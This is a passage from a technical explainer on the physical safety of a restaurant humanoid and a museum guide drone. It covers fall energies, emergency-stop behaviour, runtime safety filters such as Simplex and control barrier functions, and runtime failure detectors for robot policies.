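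A workable compromise is to let the host walk at full speed when nobody is near and slow to a speed at which contact is tolerable as it approaches people. Software has to make that switch, so the speed limit depends on detecting people in time. The restaurant could instead widen the aisle or send the host along a wall without tables, neither of which needs a sensor.

### The energy of a falling drone

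The museum's 1-kilogram drone has half a joule of kinetic energy in normal flight at one metre a second. If its motors fail at its maximum height of 2.5 metres, it hits the floor with about 25 joules. It would hit the head of a person 1.7 metres tall with about 8 joules. The Amazon MK30 that switched off 66 metres above the ground in Oregon could have landed with about 23,000 joules. That is more than 900 times the energy of the museum drone hitting the floor, and no practical padding would have protected somebody underneath.

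The museum drone can also cause harm. The show drone that seriously injured a child in Orlando weighed about the same. ISO permits a force of 130 newtons on the skull and assumes a stiffness of 150 newtons per millimetre and a head mass of 4.4 kilograms. With these values, the contact formula implies that a rigid 1-kilogram drone should hit a head at no more than 0.37 metres a second. The museum drone flies at up to one metre a second, and if it fell 80 centimetres onto a head, it would hit at about four metres a second.

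A springy cage could make up for some of this. If the cage acts as a second spring, it has to compress by about 5 millimetres under 130 newtons to make a collision at one metre a second acceptable. To cushion the fall onto a head, it would have to compress by about 10 centimetres, which is a lot for a drone 40 centimetres across. The museum could therefore expect a good cage to make bumps in flight acceptable, but it would have to prevent falls or fly the drone lower.

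### Guards, parachutes and helium

A cage also keeps fingers away from the propellers. A finer mesh does this better, but it adds weight and obstructs the airflow that keeps the drone up. *Cuddle-Fish* (Xu, Shao and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research on this conflict between complete protection and flight performance. It adds that people may still find a guarded drone frightening because of its noise and wind, and because it tilts whenever it moves, which can look like the start of a crash.

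Parachutes need time to open. The museum drone would reach a visitor's head in 0.4 seconds, too soon for a parachute to help. An MK30 that lost power at 66 metres would hit the ground in 3.7 seconds, but from its delivery height of 13 feet it would take only 0.9 seconds. If a parachute slowed the drone to 5 metres a second during the fall from 66 metres, it would land with about 450 joules, 98% less than without one but still enough to injure someone badly.

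The parachute would also need its own trigger. If the software that registered a false landing in Oregon had also controlled a parachute, it would not have detected a need to release it. A separate free-fall sensor could have released the parachute, but it might occasionally do so during a normal flight.

Xu and colleagues built Cuddle-Fish, a flying robot without propellers. It has a helium-filled body one metre long and two soft wings that flap at most once a second. It weighs 70 grams and floats almost by itself, so if it loses power it drifts or slowly sinks instead of falling. Even at one metre a second it would have 0.035 joules of kinetic energy, less than the 0.056 joules that correspond to ISO's force limit for the skull.

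Twenty-four people took part in demonstrations in which the robot moved close to them. They reported feeling safe, and they patted, stroked and hugged it and touched it with their cheeks unprompted. One of the researchers steered the robot by remote control, so the study is weak evidence of how people would respond to its autonomous behaviour. The study also measured how safe people felt rather than whether the robot could injure them, though a robot this light is unlikely to do so.

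A floating guide's weakness is that it can carry very little. A litre of helium lifts about one gram, so the museum would need about 1,000 litres to lift its 1-kilogram drone. A sphere of that volume is 1.24 metres across and wouldn't fit through an ordinary door. The guide would have to do without most of the drone's sensors and battery, perhaps by using cameras and computers installed in the gallery. A draught from the staircase could also push it off course much more easily than it could push a heavier drone.

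### Where an emergency stop leaves the robot

An industrial arm on a fixed base can brake its joints and stay where it is, but a drone falls when it loses power, and so does a two-legged robot that has to keep balancing. The host has about 10 joules of kinetic energy when it walks at full speed, but it can release about 200 joules by falling, because its centre of gravity is 0.7 metres above the floor. An emergency stop that cuts power to the motors can therefore make the robot far more dangerous than it was while walking.

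If the host falls over without bending, it can reach 1.3 metres from its feet, and its head hits the floor at about 6 metres a second. From the middle of the aisle, it could land on guests on either side. *Toward Machine Risk Perception* (2026) sorts 126 recorded events between people and humanoids into twelve types. Falls onto a person are the most common, at 14.3%, and mishaps during a stop or restart account for another 4.8%.

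According to AgiBot's manual, the X2's emergency stop releases all the joints, so the robot collapses, and AgiBot advises keeping it in a protective frame. An operator triggers the stop by pressing three buttons at once on a game controller. If the robot in the Cupertino restaurant was an X2, a waiter who knew the combination and used it would have made the robot collapse beside a pot of boiling broth. KTVU's *Dancing robot won't stop routine at Cupertino hot pot restaurant* reports that staff eventually deactivated it and it froze in the middle of a move, which was a better result than a collapse.

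The alternatives differ mainly in how much of the robot still has to work:

| Response | What has to work | Remaining danger |
|---|---|---|
| Host stands and balances | Motors, battery and balance software | It falls if the battery runs out or someone pushes it hard |
| Host kneels, then switches off | The same, until it is down | It may kneel on a foot or lose its balance on the way |
| Host sinks with its joints resisting | Main controller and joint electronics | It falls more slowly, but in any direction |
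| Host goes limp | Only the switch | It falls at once |
| Drone lands under control | Motors, height sensor and a clear floor | It may come down on a visitor or the stairs |
| Drone switches off its motors | Only the switch | It falls at once |

In most emergencies, the host should stop walking, kneel and only then cut the power. Kneeling might halve the height of its centre of gravity, and therefore the energy of a fall. The restaurant can switch off the power while the robot kneels to check that it stays up. It might not. AgiBot warns that the X2 may need help to keep its balance while crouching, and the robot needs a bench with a backrest to sit down.

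Going limp should be the last resort, for a host robot that ignores the command to kneel or is already hurting someone. The two commands need separate buttons, and the bigger one should make the robot kneel, because a waiter under pressure will press whatever is biggest. Even for industrial robots, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025) distinguishes between emergency, protective and normal stops.

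The museum drone takes five seconds to descend from 2.5 metres at half a metre a second, long enough for a visitor to walk underneath. It could announce the landing, hover until the floor below is clear and then come down. Hovering drains the battery, so the drone has to keep enough charge in reserve for the wait. The person it is guiding also needs to hear that the tour has stopped and where the stairs are.

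Developers can make falls less severe when these responses fail. *SafeFall* (2025) describes a learned controller that takes over when a humanoid starts to fall. In more than 5,000 simulated falls, it reduced the peak contact force by 68% compared with leaving the walking policy in control. But it protects the robot's head and hands, partly by stretching out an arm to absorb energy, and that arm could hit a bystander. The controller also works only while the robot has power.

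Padding still works when a robot loses power. For *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (2026), researchers made a humanoid with soft protectors slip, trip and lose power, and it suffered no structural damage. Pressure over most of the contact area stayed below 10 megapascals, or 1,000 newtons per square centimetre. That is low enough for a robot's shell, but Zanella and colleagues associate pressures above that level with the prick of a needle. To test whether the padding also protects guests, a developer would have to repeat the falls onto a dummy.

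### Harm that force limits do not cover

A nudge too weak to hurt anyone directly can tip over a pot of soup. The OECD monitor's entry on the Cupertino robot lists burns among the possible injuries, and no limit on contact force would prevent them. The rule that keeps the host 30 centimetres from a table's edge protects against these burns better than a softer arm would.

The calculated speed limit is also too high for sharp objects. Zanella and colleagues point out that the permitted speed is proportional to the area of contact, and the usual force limits assume an area of up to one square centimetre. A knife tip of one square millimetre would reduce the host's speed limit for contact with a chest from 1.5 metres a second to 1.5 centimetres a second, so the only sensible rule is that the host doesn't carry knives.

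Force limits also do not prevent startled reactions, which make up 6.3% of the events in *Toward Machine Risk Perception*, or stop a drone from leading its visitor towards the stairs.

The limits come from tests at the University of Mainz, where researchers pressed on 29 parts of the body in 100 people, all healthy adults, and recorded when it began to hurt. According to DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements*, they applied the pressure slowly, with a small plunger. Pain normally begins well before injury, which gives healthy adults a margin of safety, but a toddler or a guest with brittle bones may not have the same margin. If such a guest could tolerate only half the force, the permitted speed would also be halved.

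Adjusting the formula for a child can even make it less safe. With the host's full 30 kilograms as the robot's mass, the formula permits 0.43 metres a second for contact with an adult's chest. If an engineer replaces the adult's 40 kilograms with a child's 15 and changes nothing else, the limit rises to 0.56, because a lighter body is easier to push away. Here, though, being pushed away means being knocked over. At its normal walking speed, the host would push the child along at half a metre a second or more, and the formula doesn't include what the child's head hits next. The restaurant should therefore also walk the host into a freestanding, child-sized dummy and record whether the dummy falls.

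## Software that overrides an unsafe command

The restaurant's host has to slow down near guests, and the museum's drone has to stay away from the stairs, whatever their policies command. A safety filter is software that enforces such limits by checking each command from the policy and replacing any that would break a limit. The policy stays just as unpredictable, but the assessor can concentrate on verifying the filter, which is much simpler.

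Fighter jets already have a filter of this kind, though it overrides a pilot instead of a policy. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out during a hard turn over Arizona, and the F-16 dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000. An automatic system then rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the jet recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses this rescue to introduce run-time assurance, the engineering term for such designs. A run-time assurance system doesn't depend on how the pilot or policy reaches a decision, so engineers don't have to verify the system again every time a developer retrains the policy.

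### A policy and a simpler fallback

The oldest design of this kind is the Simplex architecture, from 1998. It has an untrusted controller that performs well, a trusted fallback controller that is simple enough to verify, and a rule for switching between them. For the museum drone, the fallback might brake and hover. Before each command takes effect, the software predicts where the command would put the drone. If the fallback could still keep everyone safe with the drone there, the command goes through. Otherwise the fallback takes over immediately.

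*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state "recoverable" if the fallback can still keep the system safe from there. Some states are unrecoverable even though nothing has gone wrong yet. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car travelling at 100 miles an hour, two feet from a wall. The car hasn't hit anything, but it can no longer stop in time. A switching rule based only on distance would therefore trigger the fallback too late at high speed.

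The designer also has to decide when to return control to the policy. If the policy gets control back as soon as the danger has passed, it may repeat the unsafe command, making the drone jerk back and forth between flying and braking. A latched design keeps the fallback in control until a separate condition is met, such as a clear path for two seconds.

Sometimes the best fallback is too complex to verify. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, prove that checks during operation can replace advance verification of the fallback. In designs like this, the robot always carries a complete, checked plan for getting to safety. It accepts a new command only if the fallback can produce another such plan for the state the command would lead to. Otherwise, the robot carries out the saved plan. In one of their case studies,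 neural networks prevented collisions between F-16s even though the networks occasionally output unsafe commands.

### The aviation standard

The standards organisation ASTM has turned this architecture into a standard for aircraft, F3269. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) is mainly for drones of all sizes, and it lets developers use software that they could not certify in the traditional way. Applied to the museum drone, its components might look like this:

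| Component | Museum drone |
|---|---|
| Complex function, which nobody has verified | The policy that leads the tour |
| Input manager, which checks incoming data | Software that compares the camera's distance estimate with an ultrasonic sensor's |
| Safety monitor, which detects misbehaviour | Software that calculates whether the drone can still stop in time |
| Switch | Software that passes on either the policy's command or the fallback's |
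| Recovery function | Brake, hover, then land once the floor is clear |

Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who worked on the standard, explain in *ASTM F3269* how demanding it is. If a failure of the policy could kill someone, the components around it must meet the level of assurance that the policy would have needed. The developer must also show that, in every situation where the policy will operate, a monitor can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, the developer must add it or rule out that situation. For example, the museum drone can't land safely when it is above the staircase, so the museum must provide another way to recover there or keep the drone out of that area.

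According to ASTM, the standard also lets developers upgrade the policy after certification with little new approval work. But if an update makes the drone fly faster than the monitor's braking calculation allows for, the developer has to redo the calculation.

### Braking for a visitor

Suppose the museum extends the operating conditions to let the drone return to its charger at 3 metres a second, three times its tour speed, when a gallery is almost empty. The drone must stay at least 2 metres away from everyone, and it can brake at 3 metres per second squared. Its braking distance is its speed squared divided by twice its deceleration, $3^2/(2 \times 3)$, or 1.5 metres, so it has to start braking 3.5 metres away from a visitor who is standing still. If it takes 0.3 seconds to detect the visitor and react, it covers another 0.9 metres, so the visitor must be at least 4.4 metres away when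 the drone's sensors first pick them up.

A control barrier function turns this calculation into a limit on every command. It is a number that is positive while the drone can still stop in time and zero when it only just can. Leaving out the delay, a suitable function is

$$h = d - 2 - \frac{v^2}{2a},$$

where $d$ is the distance to the visitor, $v$ is the drone's speed towards them and $a$ is its maximum braking. In other words, $h$ is the distance the drone would have to spare if it braked as hard as possible from now on. All the states in which $h$ is zero or more form the safe set. To keep the drone inside it, each command must satisfy the condition

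$$\dot h \ge -\alpha h,$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\alpha$ is a positive number chosen by the engineer. The spare distance may shrink quickly while there is plenty of it, but it may not shrink at all once it reaches zero. A drone that starts in the safe set therefore never leaves it. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots*, state the condition in a more general form, in which $\alpha$ can be a function.

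For a drone flying straight at a visitor, the condition limits its acceleration $u$ towards them to

$$u \le a\left(\frac{\alpha h}{v} - 1\right).$$

If $\alpha$ is 2 per second and the drone is flying at 3 metres a second, the limits are:

| Distance to the visitor | Spare distance $h$ | What the drone may do |
|---|---|---|
| 8 m | 4.5 m | Accelerate at up to 6 m/s² |
| 5 m | 1.5 m | Hold its speed |
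| 4.25 m | 0.75 m | Brake at 1.5 m/s² or harder |
| 3.5 m | 0 | Brake at 3 m/s² |

With $\alpha$ at 10, the drone could hold its speed until it was 3.8 metres away, but would then have to brake much more abruptly. Visitors would probably prefer the lower value, while a museum that wants the drone back on its charger quickly might prefer the higher one.

The filter then picks the permitted command closest to the one the policy asked for:

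$$\min_u \; \lVert u - u_{\text{policy}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{such that} \quad \dot h \ge -\alpha h.$$

If the policy is already braking hard enough, the filter passes its command through unchanged. If the policy commands a diagonal path past the visitor, the filter reduces only the part of the movement that would bring the drone closer too fast, so the drone can still move sideways. Each additional visitor adds another limit, and the drone's computer recalculates the command under all the limits in every control cycle. A Simplex switch would intervene later and then brake at full strength.

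### Geofences

A filter can enforce a geofence in the same way, using the distance to a fixed line instead of the distance to a person. At its touring speed of 1 metre a second, the museum drone covers 30 centimetres during the delay and needs another 17 centimetres to brake. If its position estimate can be off by 20 centimetres, the filter has to start reacting 67 centimetres before the fence around the staircase. This limit is easier to guarantee than the distance to a visitor because the staircase doesn't move.

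The fence has to be in the right place. At the drone show in Orlando, the fence was misplaced, and even a perfect filter would have enforced it where it was. A museum employee could check the fence by carrying the drone, with its motors off, along a strip of tape on the floor and watching its position on a screen.

Limits can also conflict. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and cross a geofence. If separate monitors handle the two dangers in order of urgency, the aircraft may avoid the ground and then cross the geofence. A single system that considers both could look for a manoeuvre that satisfies both limits, but it costs more to develop. In the museum, a visitor might walk towards the drone while the staircase fence is right behind it. The developer has to decide in advance which limit to relax, because an optimiser cannot find a permitted command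 when two limits are incompatible.

### Calculating what can still happen

The braking formula works because the drone is heading straight for one person. When movements are more complicated, engineers can use reachability analysis, which calculates every state a system could get into. It can also work backwards from a collision to find the states in which a collision is no longer avoidable. Hu (2026), in *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference*, describes this as a game between a robot and a person who makes the worst possible moves:

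$$V(x) = \min\Big\{g(x),\; \max_{u_{\text{robot}}}\, \min_{u_{\text{person}}} V(x_{\text{next}})\Big\}.$$

Here $g(x)$ is the safety margin in state $x$, such as the distance to the visitor minus 2 metres, and $V(x)$ is the smallest margin that will ever occur if the robot responds as well as possible. The traditional method of finding $V$ works as follows:

1. The engineer divides every state variable, such as position or speed, into small steps, which creates a grid of possible states.
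2. The computer starts with the margin $g$ at each grid point.
3. At each point, it looks for the robot's best command against the person's worst move. If the resulting state has a lower value, it lowers the value of the point to match.
4. It repeats this until the values stop changing.

The robot can still keep its distance wherever $V$ is zero or more. The filter intervenes when $V$ gets close to zero and otherwise leaves the policy's commands unchanged.

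The difficulty is that the grid grows rapidly with each added variable. Two variables for the drone's position relative to a visitor and two for its velocity, each divided into 50 steps, make 6.25 million points, which a laptop can handle. Adding height and vertical speed raises the total to about 16 billion. A second visitor adds two more variables and raises it to about 39 trillion. Hu puts the practical limit of grid methods at about seven variables. A humanoid with 25 joints has at least 50, an angle and a speed for each joint.

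An engineer can avoid this by leaving variables out. The museum could calculate the grid for one visitor and apply it to each visitor separately, but then the drone might avoid one person by moving into the path of another. An engineer can also train a neural network to approximate $V$ without a grid. Such networks can handle far more variables, but nothing guarantees that their values are correct, so the filter has the same weakness as the policy it is supposed to control.

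Engineers can then test the filter on a large sample. Hu started 20,000 simulated encounters from states that a learned filter rated as safe, and 438 ended in a safety failure. This result supports the claim, with 99.999% confidence, that at least 97.34% of such encounters are safe. This is a statistical estimate, like those from robot trials, and it holds only for encounters like the simulated ones.

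### Taking people's intentions into account

A filter that accounts for everything a person could do will often stop a robot unnecessarily. Hu tested a filter that narrows down the possibilities as the person moves. In the simulation, a self-driving car meets someone crossing the road who may be a pedestrian, moving at up to 2 metres a second, or a Segway rider, moving at up to 8, and who may be heading for any of nine places. The car assigns a probability to each possibility and updates it as the person moves. Once a possibility becomes unlikely enough, the filter stops accounting for it. Hu calls this a belief-space filter because it uses these probabilities, known as the car's belief, as well as everyone's position.

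In 1,000 trials against a simulated person trained to cause failures, the belief-space filter kept the car safe in 94.3% of trials, and the car completed its task in 99.8%. With a learned filter that considered only positions and speeds, the car was safe in 77.7% of trials and finished in time in 37.6%. Surprisingly, this second filter was more cautious but less safe. Perhaps hardly any situation is safe against someone who might do anything, so this filter often had no good option left.

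The simulated person also learned to move ambiguously, so that the car couldn't tell which explanation was right. The car's assumptions about the person were wrong in 475 of the 20,000 test encounters, and 338 of those ended in a safety failure, compared with only 100 of the other 19,525. Hu therefore trained a second network to recognise situations where the car was likely to misjudge the person, and excluded them. The certified safety level rose to 99.21% in the remaining situations. In the excluded ones, the car would need a more cautious filter or a human driver.

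Even at 99.21%, one encounter in 127 could end in a failure, or about one every six hours at 20 encounters an hour. The real rate should be lower because restaurant guests don't usually try to make a robot hit them, but we can't tell from the simulation how much lower.

### Filters on real robots

Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025), in *Safe-ROS*, added a simple filter to a four-wheeled inspection robot for nuclear sites. The robot's standard navigation software plans the route. A separate program monitors the lidar and requests a stop when an obstacle is within 5 centimetres. A third program, between the navigation software and the motors, then replaces every speed command with zero. The stopping program has only one rule, so the researchers could prove properties of its logic. In simulation, the filter intervened so often that they had to adjust the navigation software. In the laboratory,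 the robot stopped every time they moved cones and barrels into its path.

The 5-centimetre rule doesn't take the robot's speed into account. If the robot reacted in a tenth of a second and braked at 3 metres per second squared, it would hit the obstacle at any speed above about 32 centimetres a second. The navigation software and the filter also shared a lidar and a computer, so one fault could disable both. Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge this and say a final version should separate the two.

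Phillips, Tran and Bradley (2026), in *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification*, tested reachability analysis outdoors on eight drones. Every half second, each drone calculates a box containing all the positions it could reach in the next four seconds, allowing 1.5 metres for position errors. It sends this box to the others by radio. If its own box overlaps with one it receives, it brakes and hovers until the ground station gives the all-clear. The researchers ordered all the drones to fly to the same point at the same height. Over 140 flights, the drones detected all 140 forced collisions, on average 3.2 seconds ahead.

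By the rule of three, the true miss rate could be as high as about 2% even though all 140 detections succeeded. The radio was the weakest part. Calculating a box took about 5 milliseconds, but sending it usually took 300 to 500, and only about 60% of the messages arrived. Phillips and colleagues argue that at least one of five messages will get through 99% of the time. That holds if messages are lost independently, but a building between two drones could block all five. The museum would also have the problem that its visitors don't broadcast where they are about to walk.

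*Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (Liu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter based on a control barrier function. An operator in a virtual-reality headset moved the arms of a Unitree G1 humanoid to operate one of two neighbouring electrical switches. The filter kept the tool on the robot's wrist at least 5 centimetres from the other switch and changed the operator's commands as little as possible. If the tool reached this boundary and the operator kept pushing towards the wrong switch, the arm returned to its starting position and waited for a new authorisation.

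The robot operated the right switch in 10 of 12 rounds and never operated the wrong one. It failed only in the two rounds when the target changed. In a separate simulated task with push-buttons, all nine runs with the filter ended safely, compared with five of nine without it. Twelve rounds are too few to rule out even a 20% rate of wrong operations. The robot also built its model of the scene only once, while standing still, so the model would not have included a person who reached in afterwards. The experiment doesn't show whether such a filter would work on a walking robot, because the G1 stood in one place while it worked.

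### When the assumptions are wrong

A filter's guarantee depends on what its designer assumed. Suppose the museum drone starts to react 4.4 metres from a visitor, as calculated, and expects to stop 2 metres away:

| What is different | Distance when the drone stops |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 m |
| The camera overestimates the distance by 50 cm | 1.5 m |
| The drone brakes at only 2 m/s² | 1.25 m |
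| The visitor walks towards it at 1.6 m/s | None: they meet just before it stops |

Engineers can protect against a wrong measurement by using sensors that fail for different reasons, since a second copy of the same camera would misread the same glass door. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) therefore recommends combining different algorithms or types of sensor, and extends the Simplex architecture from control to perception. The filter must also do no harm when its data are bad. The F-16's system checks its inputs and doesn't intervene if a system it relies on has failed, because a navigation fault could otherwise make it roll the jet upside down and pull it into the ground. A drone with no pilot also needs a fallback that works without the faulty sensor.

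Lee and colleagues accept that a robot may leave the safe set when it doesn't move as predicted, but they limit how far. Their version of the control barrier function keeps the robot within a slightly larger set as long as disturbances, such as a push or a sluggish motor, stay below an assumed size. The designer can then add the difference between the two sets to the minimum distance. If the museum expects the drone's braking to drop to 2 metres per second squared when its battery is low, it could set the filter's minimum distance to 2.75 metres instead of 2. Lee and colleagues tested their filter on a real humanoid in three situations: walking, balancing on one leg and being controlled remotely by a person.

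People's movements are harder to bound than a motor's. If the drone allows for visitors who walk towards it at 1.6 metres a second, it has to react when they are 6.5 metres away. A child running at 3 metres a second would still end up only 18 centimetres from it, and once the drone has stopped, nothing prevents the child from walking up to it. The museum can therefore promise that the drone won't fly towards anyone within 2 metres, but not that people will stay 2 metres away from it. The filter in *Can I join you?* (2026), for humanoids that move in groups, has a similar limit. It can't control one of the robots, which a person steers, so the paper describes the filter as a safety intervention and not a guarantee against collisions.

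It also helps to monitor the assumptions behind a safety argument. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends letting a learned controller act freely only while those assumptions hold. The museum drone could test its brakes before each flight, and its software could block flight at 3 metres a second if the brakes are weak or more than two people are in the gallery. Some assumptions cannot be tested this way, and for those a developer may have to rely on learned software that warns of an approaching failure.

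### Filters that stop the robot too often

If a drone must stay at least 2 metres from every visitor, each visitor closes off a circle of 12.6 square metres. When 20 visitors are spread across a gallery of 200 square metres, there are only 10 square metres per visitor, so the drone may have nowhere to fly without breaking the rule. It would then hover until its battery ran low, stranding the visitor it was guiding.

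People tend to switch off a filter that intervenes unnecessarily. During the development of the F-16's system, one pilot indicated that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to disable it. Its designers therefore ranked doing no harm and not interfering above preventing collisions. They measured when pilots would pull up on their own and set the system to act only after that point, less than a second and a half before it would be too late. This suits a trained pilot, who can usually handle the danger, but a museum visitor can't be expected to, so the drone should react earlier, even if it stops unnecessarily more often.

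The museum can still reduce the number of stops. On tours, the drone flies at only 1 metre a second, so the distance limit could be 50 centimetres, and the drone would have to react 97 centimetres from a visitor who is standing still. People may not feel comfortable at that distance. The museum also needs to exempt the visitor on the tour from the general limit and set a shorter one, much as Liu and colleagues exempted the switch that the robot was supposed to touch. Filters that account for people's intentions would also help if the drone judges those intentions correctly.

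*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, 2026) aims to give the filter better movements to choose from. A vision-language-action model or another planner proposes 8 or 16 possible movements, and a learned model ranks them by expected progress and risk. A fixed set of rules then removes every movement that breaks a limit, regardless of its rank. If none is left, the robot stops, backs up to a position where it still had options, tries new proposals and finally calls a person. In 600 simulated runs, this method succeeded seven percentage points more often than the rules without the learned ranking. The learned model missed 14% of collisions, which is a good reason not to let it overrule the fixed limits.

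Zhong and colleagues also recommend reporting how often the robot resorts to each of these steps alongside its collision rate. A low collision rate is not enough by itself, because a robot could achieve one by never moving. Assessors should therefore ask for both figures from a busy afternoon, when the filter intervenes most often.

### Harm that has no distance

A filter can only enforce limits it can calculate. It can keep the host's hand 30 centimetres from the edge of a table, but it cannot stop the host from handing a guest the wrong pills or seating people by nationality, because no distance or speed is wrong in those cases. Benjumea and colleagues therefore limit their approach to safety properties that engineers can state explicitly. Engineers can often do this for a nuclear site, where operations follow strict rules, but less often for a restaurant.

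Some of these harms can be expressed as geometric limits. If a camera can recognise crutches, the filter can keep the host's hands away from them, and a limit on tilt can stop it from pouring soup into someone's lap. Liu and colleagues cite research on a robot arm that uses control barrier functions to enforce constraints based on what objects are. Such a filter depends on recognising the objects correctly, so it might not protect crutches that are under a coat. It also can't detect whether the guest has asked for the crutches.

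Other researchers train a network on examples to recognise failures. Hu mentions filters that work directly on camera images, using a learned model to predict how the scene will develop. These filters could in principle recognise a spill or a toppling stack of plates without anyone writing a formula for it. But the developer then has to show by testing that the filter recognises such failures, because the braking calculation can no longer be used to prove it.

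The most reliable way to stop a robot from handing out the wrong medicine is to restrict what it may do. A host robot can be kept from opening the medicine cabinet, and a pharmacist can check the contents of a locked tray before a care robot delivers it.

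## Detecting an approaching failure

Suppose the restaurant installs a robot arm behind the bar to put glasses of water on trays. The arm misses a glass, closes its gripper on air and carries on to the tray as if it were holding something. It has broken no limit on speed, force or distance, so a safety filter would not intervene. Next time it may grip a glass by the rim and drop it in front of a waiter. A failure detector is software that estimates during operation whether the policy is about to fail, so the robot can stop while the glass is still on the bar.

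### Signs of trouble

Many policies choose their movements partly at random, so a detector can request several plans for the same moment and compare them. The plans may differ even when nothing is wrong. For example, if a robot arm can reach a glass equally well from the left or the right, its plans will form two tight groups. Römer, Kobras and colleagues therefore measure entropy in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025), because it stays low when the plans form a few tight groups and rises when they scatter.

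But sampling ten plans instead of one made π0-FAST 2.2 times slower in tests for *SAFE* (2025). The detector in *VLA-FAIL* (2026) instead checks whether each new plan agrees with the overlapping part of the previous one, which needs hardly any extra computation. Neither method catches a policy that is consistently wrong, such as one that keeps reaching for a glass's reflection.

A detector can also look for unfamiliar inputs. Römer and colleagues use two small networks for this. One has random weights that never change, and the other is trained to copy the first one's output on images from successful runs. The copy is accurate only for images similar to those. A new tablecloth is unfamiliar but usually harmless, so their detector raises an alarm only if the scene is unfamiliar and the plans also vary widely. Over five tasks, including folding a rope and pushing a chair with real robots, it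 caught 72% of failures and gave false alarms in 16% of successful runs. A more sensitive threshold raised these figures to 91% and 35%.

The policy's internal activity provides another signal. A vision-language-action model computes thousands of intermediate numbers for each movement. *SAFE* found that in some simulated tasks, these numbers moved into the same region whenever a run was failing, whatever the task. It trained a small network on successful and failed runs to turn the numbers into a failure score in less than a millisecond. On a real arm with 13 tasks, the network gave a failed run a higher score than a successful one about 87% of the time for tasks it had been trained on, and 64% for new tasks. Guessing would achieve 50% on this measure, which is called AUROC.

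*Progress Probes P²* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) uses the internal activity to estimate how much of the task remains. If a normal run takes 20 seconds, half the task should remain after ten. If the estimate is still 80%, the robot has fallen behind, and a large enough gap sets off the alarm. The probe needs only successful runs for training, because the time left in each recording provides the right answer. It can't anticipate a sudden mistake, such as an arm dropping a glass just above the tray, because progress looks normal until then.

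Finally, a world model can predict what a planned movement will do to the scene, and the detector can check that prediction for failures such as a toppled glass. *Pre-VLA* (Sun, Guo and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a network to judge the planned movement before the robot carries it out, without predicting its effect on the scene.

### How many failures detectors catch in time

Bhardwaj and colleagues compared several detectors on 600 simulated runs of π0.5 in six tasks. Half of the runs failed. The comparison also included Robometer, a four-billion-parameter network that judges a robot's progress from video. The table shows the share of failures each detector had caught by a given point in the run, with the threshold set to give false alarms in 5% of successful runs.

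| Detector | Halfway | Three-quarters | End | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress probe | 19% | 54% | 64% | 0.03 ms |
| *SAFE*, recurrent version | 37% | 59% | 72% | 0.18 ms |
| *SAFE*, running total | 8% | 41% | 77% | 0.12 ms |
| Robometer, retrained on these tasks | 34% | 62% | 72% | 550 ms |

The version that adds up its scores over time catches the most failures but catches them late. Römer and colleagues found a similar delay with another running total. They attribute it to failed runs lasting longer, which lets their totals keep growing. Such a detector partly measures how long the run has lasted.

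Results on real robots are less consistent. On a real arm, the progress probe's AUROC was 0.92 for moving an open bag of sweets but 0.26 for pouring coffee beans, which is far worse than guessing. When Bhardwaj and colleagues left the pouring task out of the training data, the score for pouring rose to 0.84. They had only 20 test runs per task, so the figures for single tasks are unreliable.

An alarm three-quarters of the way through a run may come too late, for example after the robot has dropped a glass. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts a failure as caught only if the alarm comes no later than the failure. Its detector is trained on the part of each failed run before the mistake, because the later part only teaches it what a failed run looks like. On a real robot,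 averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%, the detector caught 48% of failures in time on familiar tasks and 26% on new ones, compared with about 20% for a random alarm.

Sun and colleagues report much better figures for single movements. In simulation, their detector caught 98% of invalid movements and rejected 4.9% of valid ones, taking about 184 milliseconds per check. But the labels "valid" and "invalid" came largely from another network's estimate of how promising a movement was, so the detector was largely trained to reproduce that network's estimates, which may be wrong.

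### Setting the alarm threshold

Every detector outputs a score, and someone has to decide how high it may rise before the alarm sounds. Conformal prediction sets this threshold using recorded runs, called calibration runs, and provides a bound on the error rate. In the simplest version that Römer and colleagues describe, with 100 successful runs and a tolerated false-alarm rate of 5%, it works like this:

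1. The bar arm places 100 glasses successfully while the detector scores every moment of each run.
2. The developer notes the highest score from each run and sorts these 100 scores from lowest to highest.
3. The developer calculates which score in the list to use as the threshold. With $n$ runs and a tolerated rate of $\alpha$, its position is
$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil = \lceil 101 \times 0.95 \rceil = 96.$$
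4. In service, the alarm sounds whenever the score exceeds the 96th score in the list.

The next successful run's highest score is equally likely to take any of the 101 places when ranked with the other 100. It sets off the alarm only if it ranks in the top five, so the chance of a false alarm is 5/101, just under 5%. This is an average over all the sets of 100 runs that the developer might have recorded. In nine out of ten such sets, the true rate will be between about 2% and 9%.

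A developer who has 100 failed runs can use the same method to limit missed failures. They record the highest score before each failure and set the threshold at the tenth lowest of these scores. The detector will then miss about 10% of similar failures. But collecting 100 failures may be dangerous. The museum can't let its drone lead 100 visitors towards the stairs, so it would have to use a simulator or dummies.

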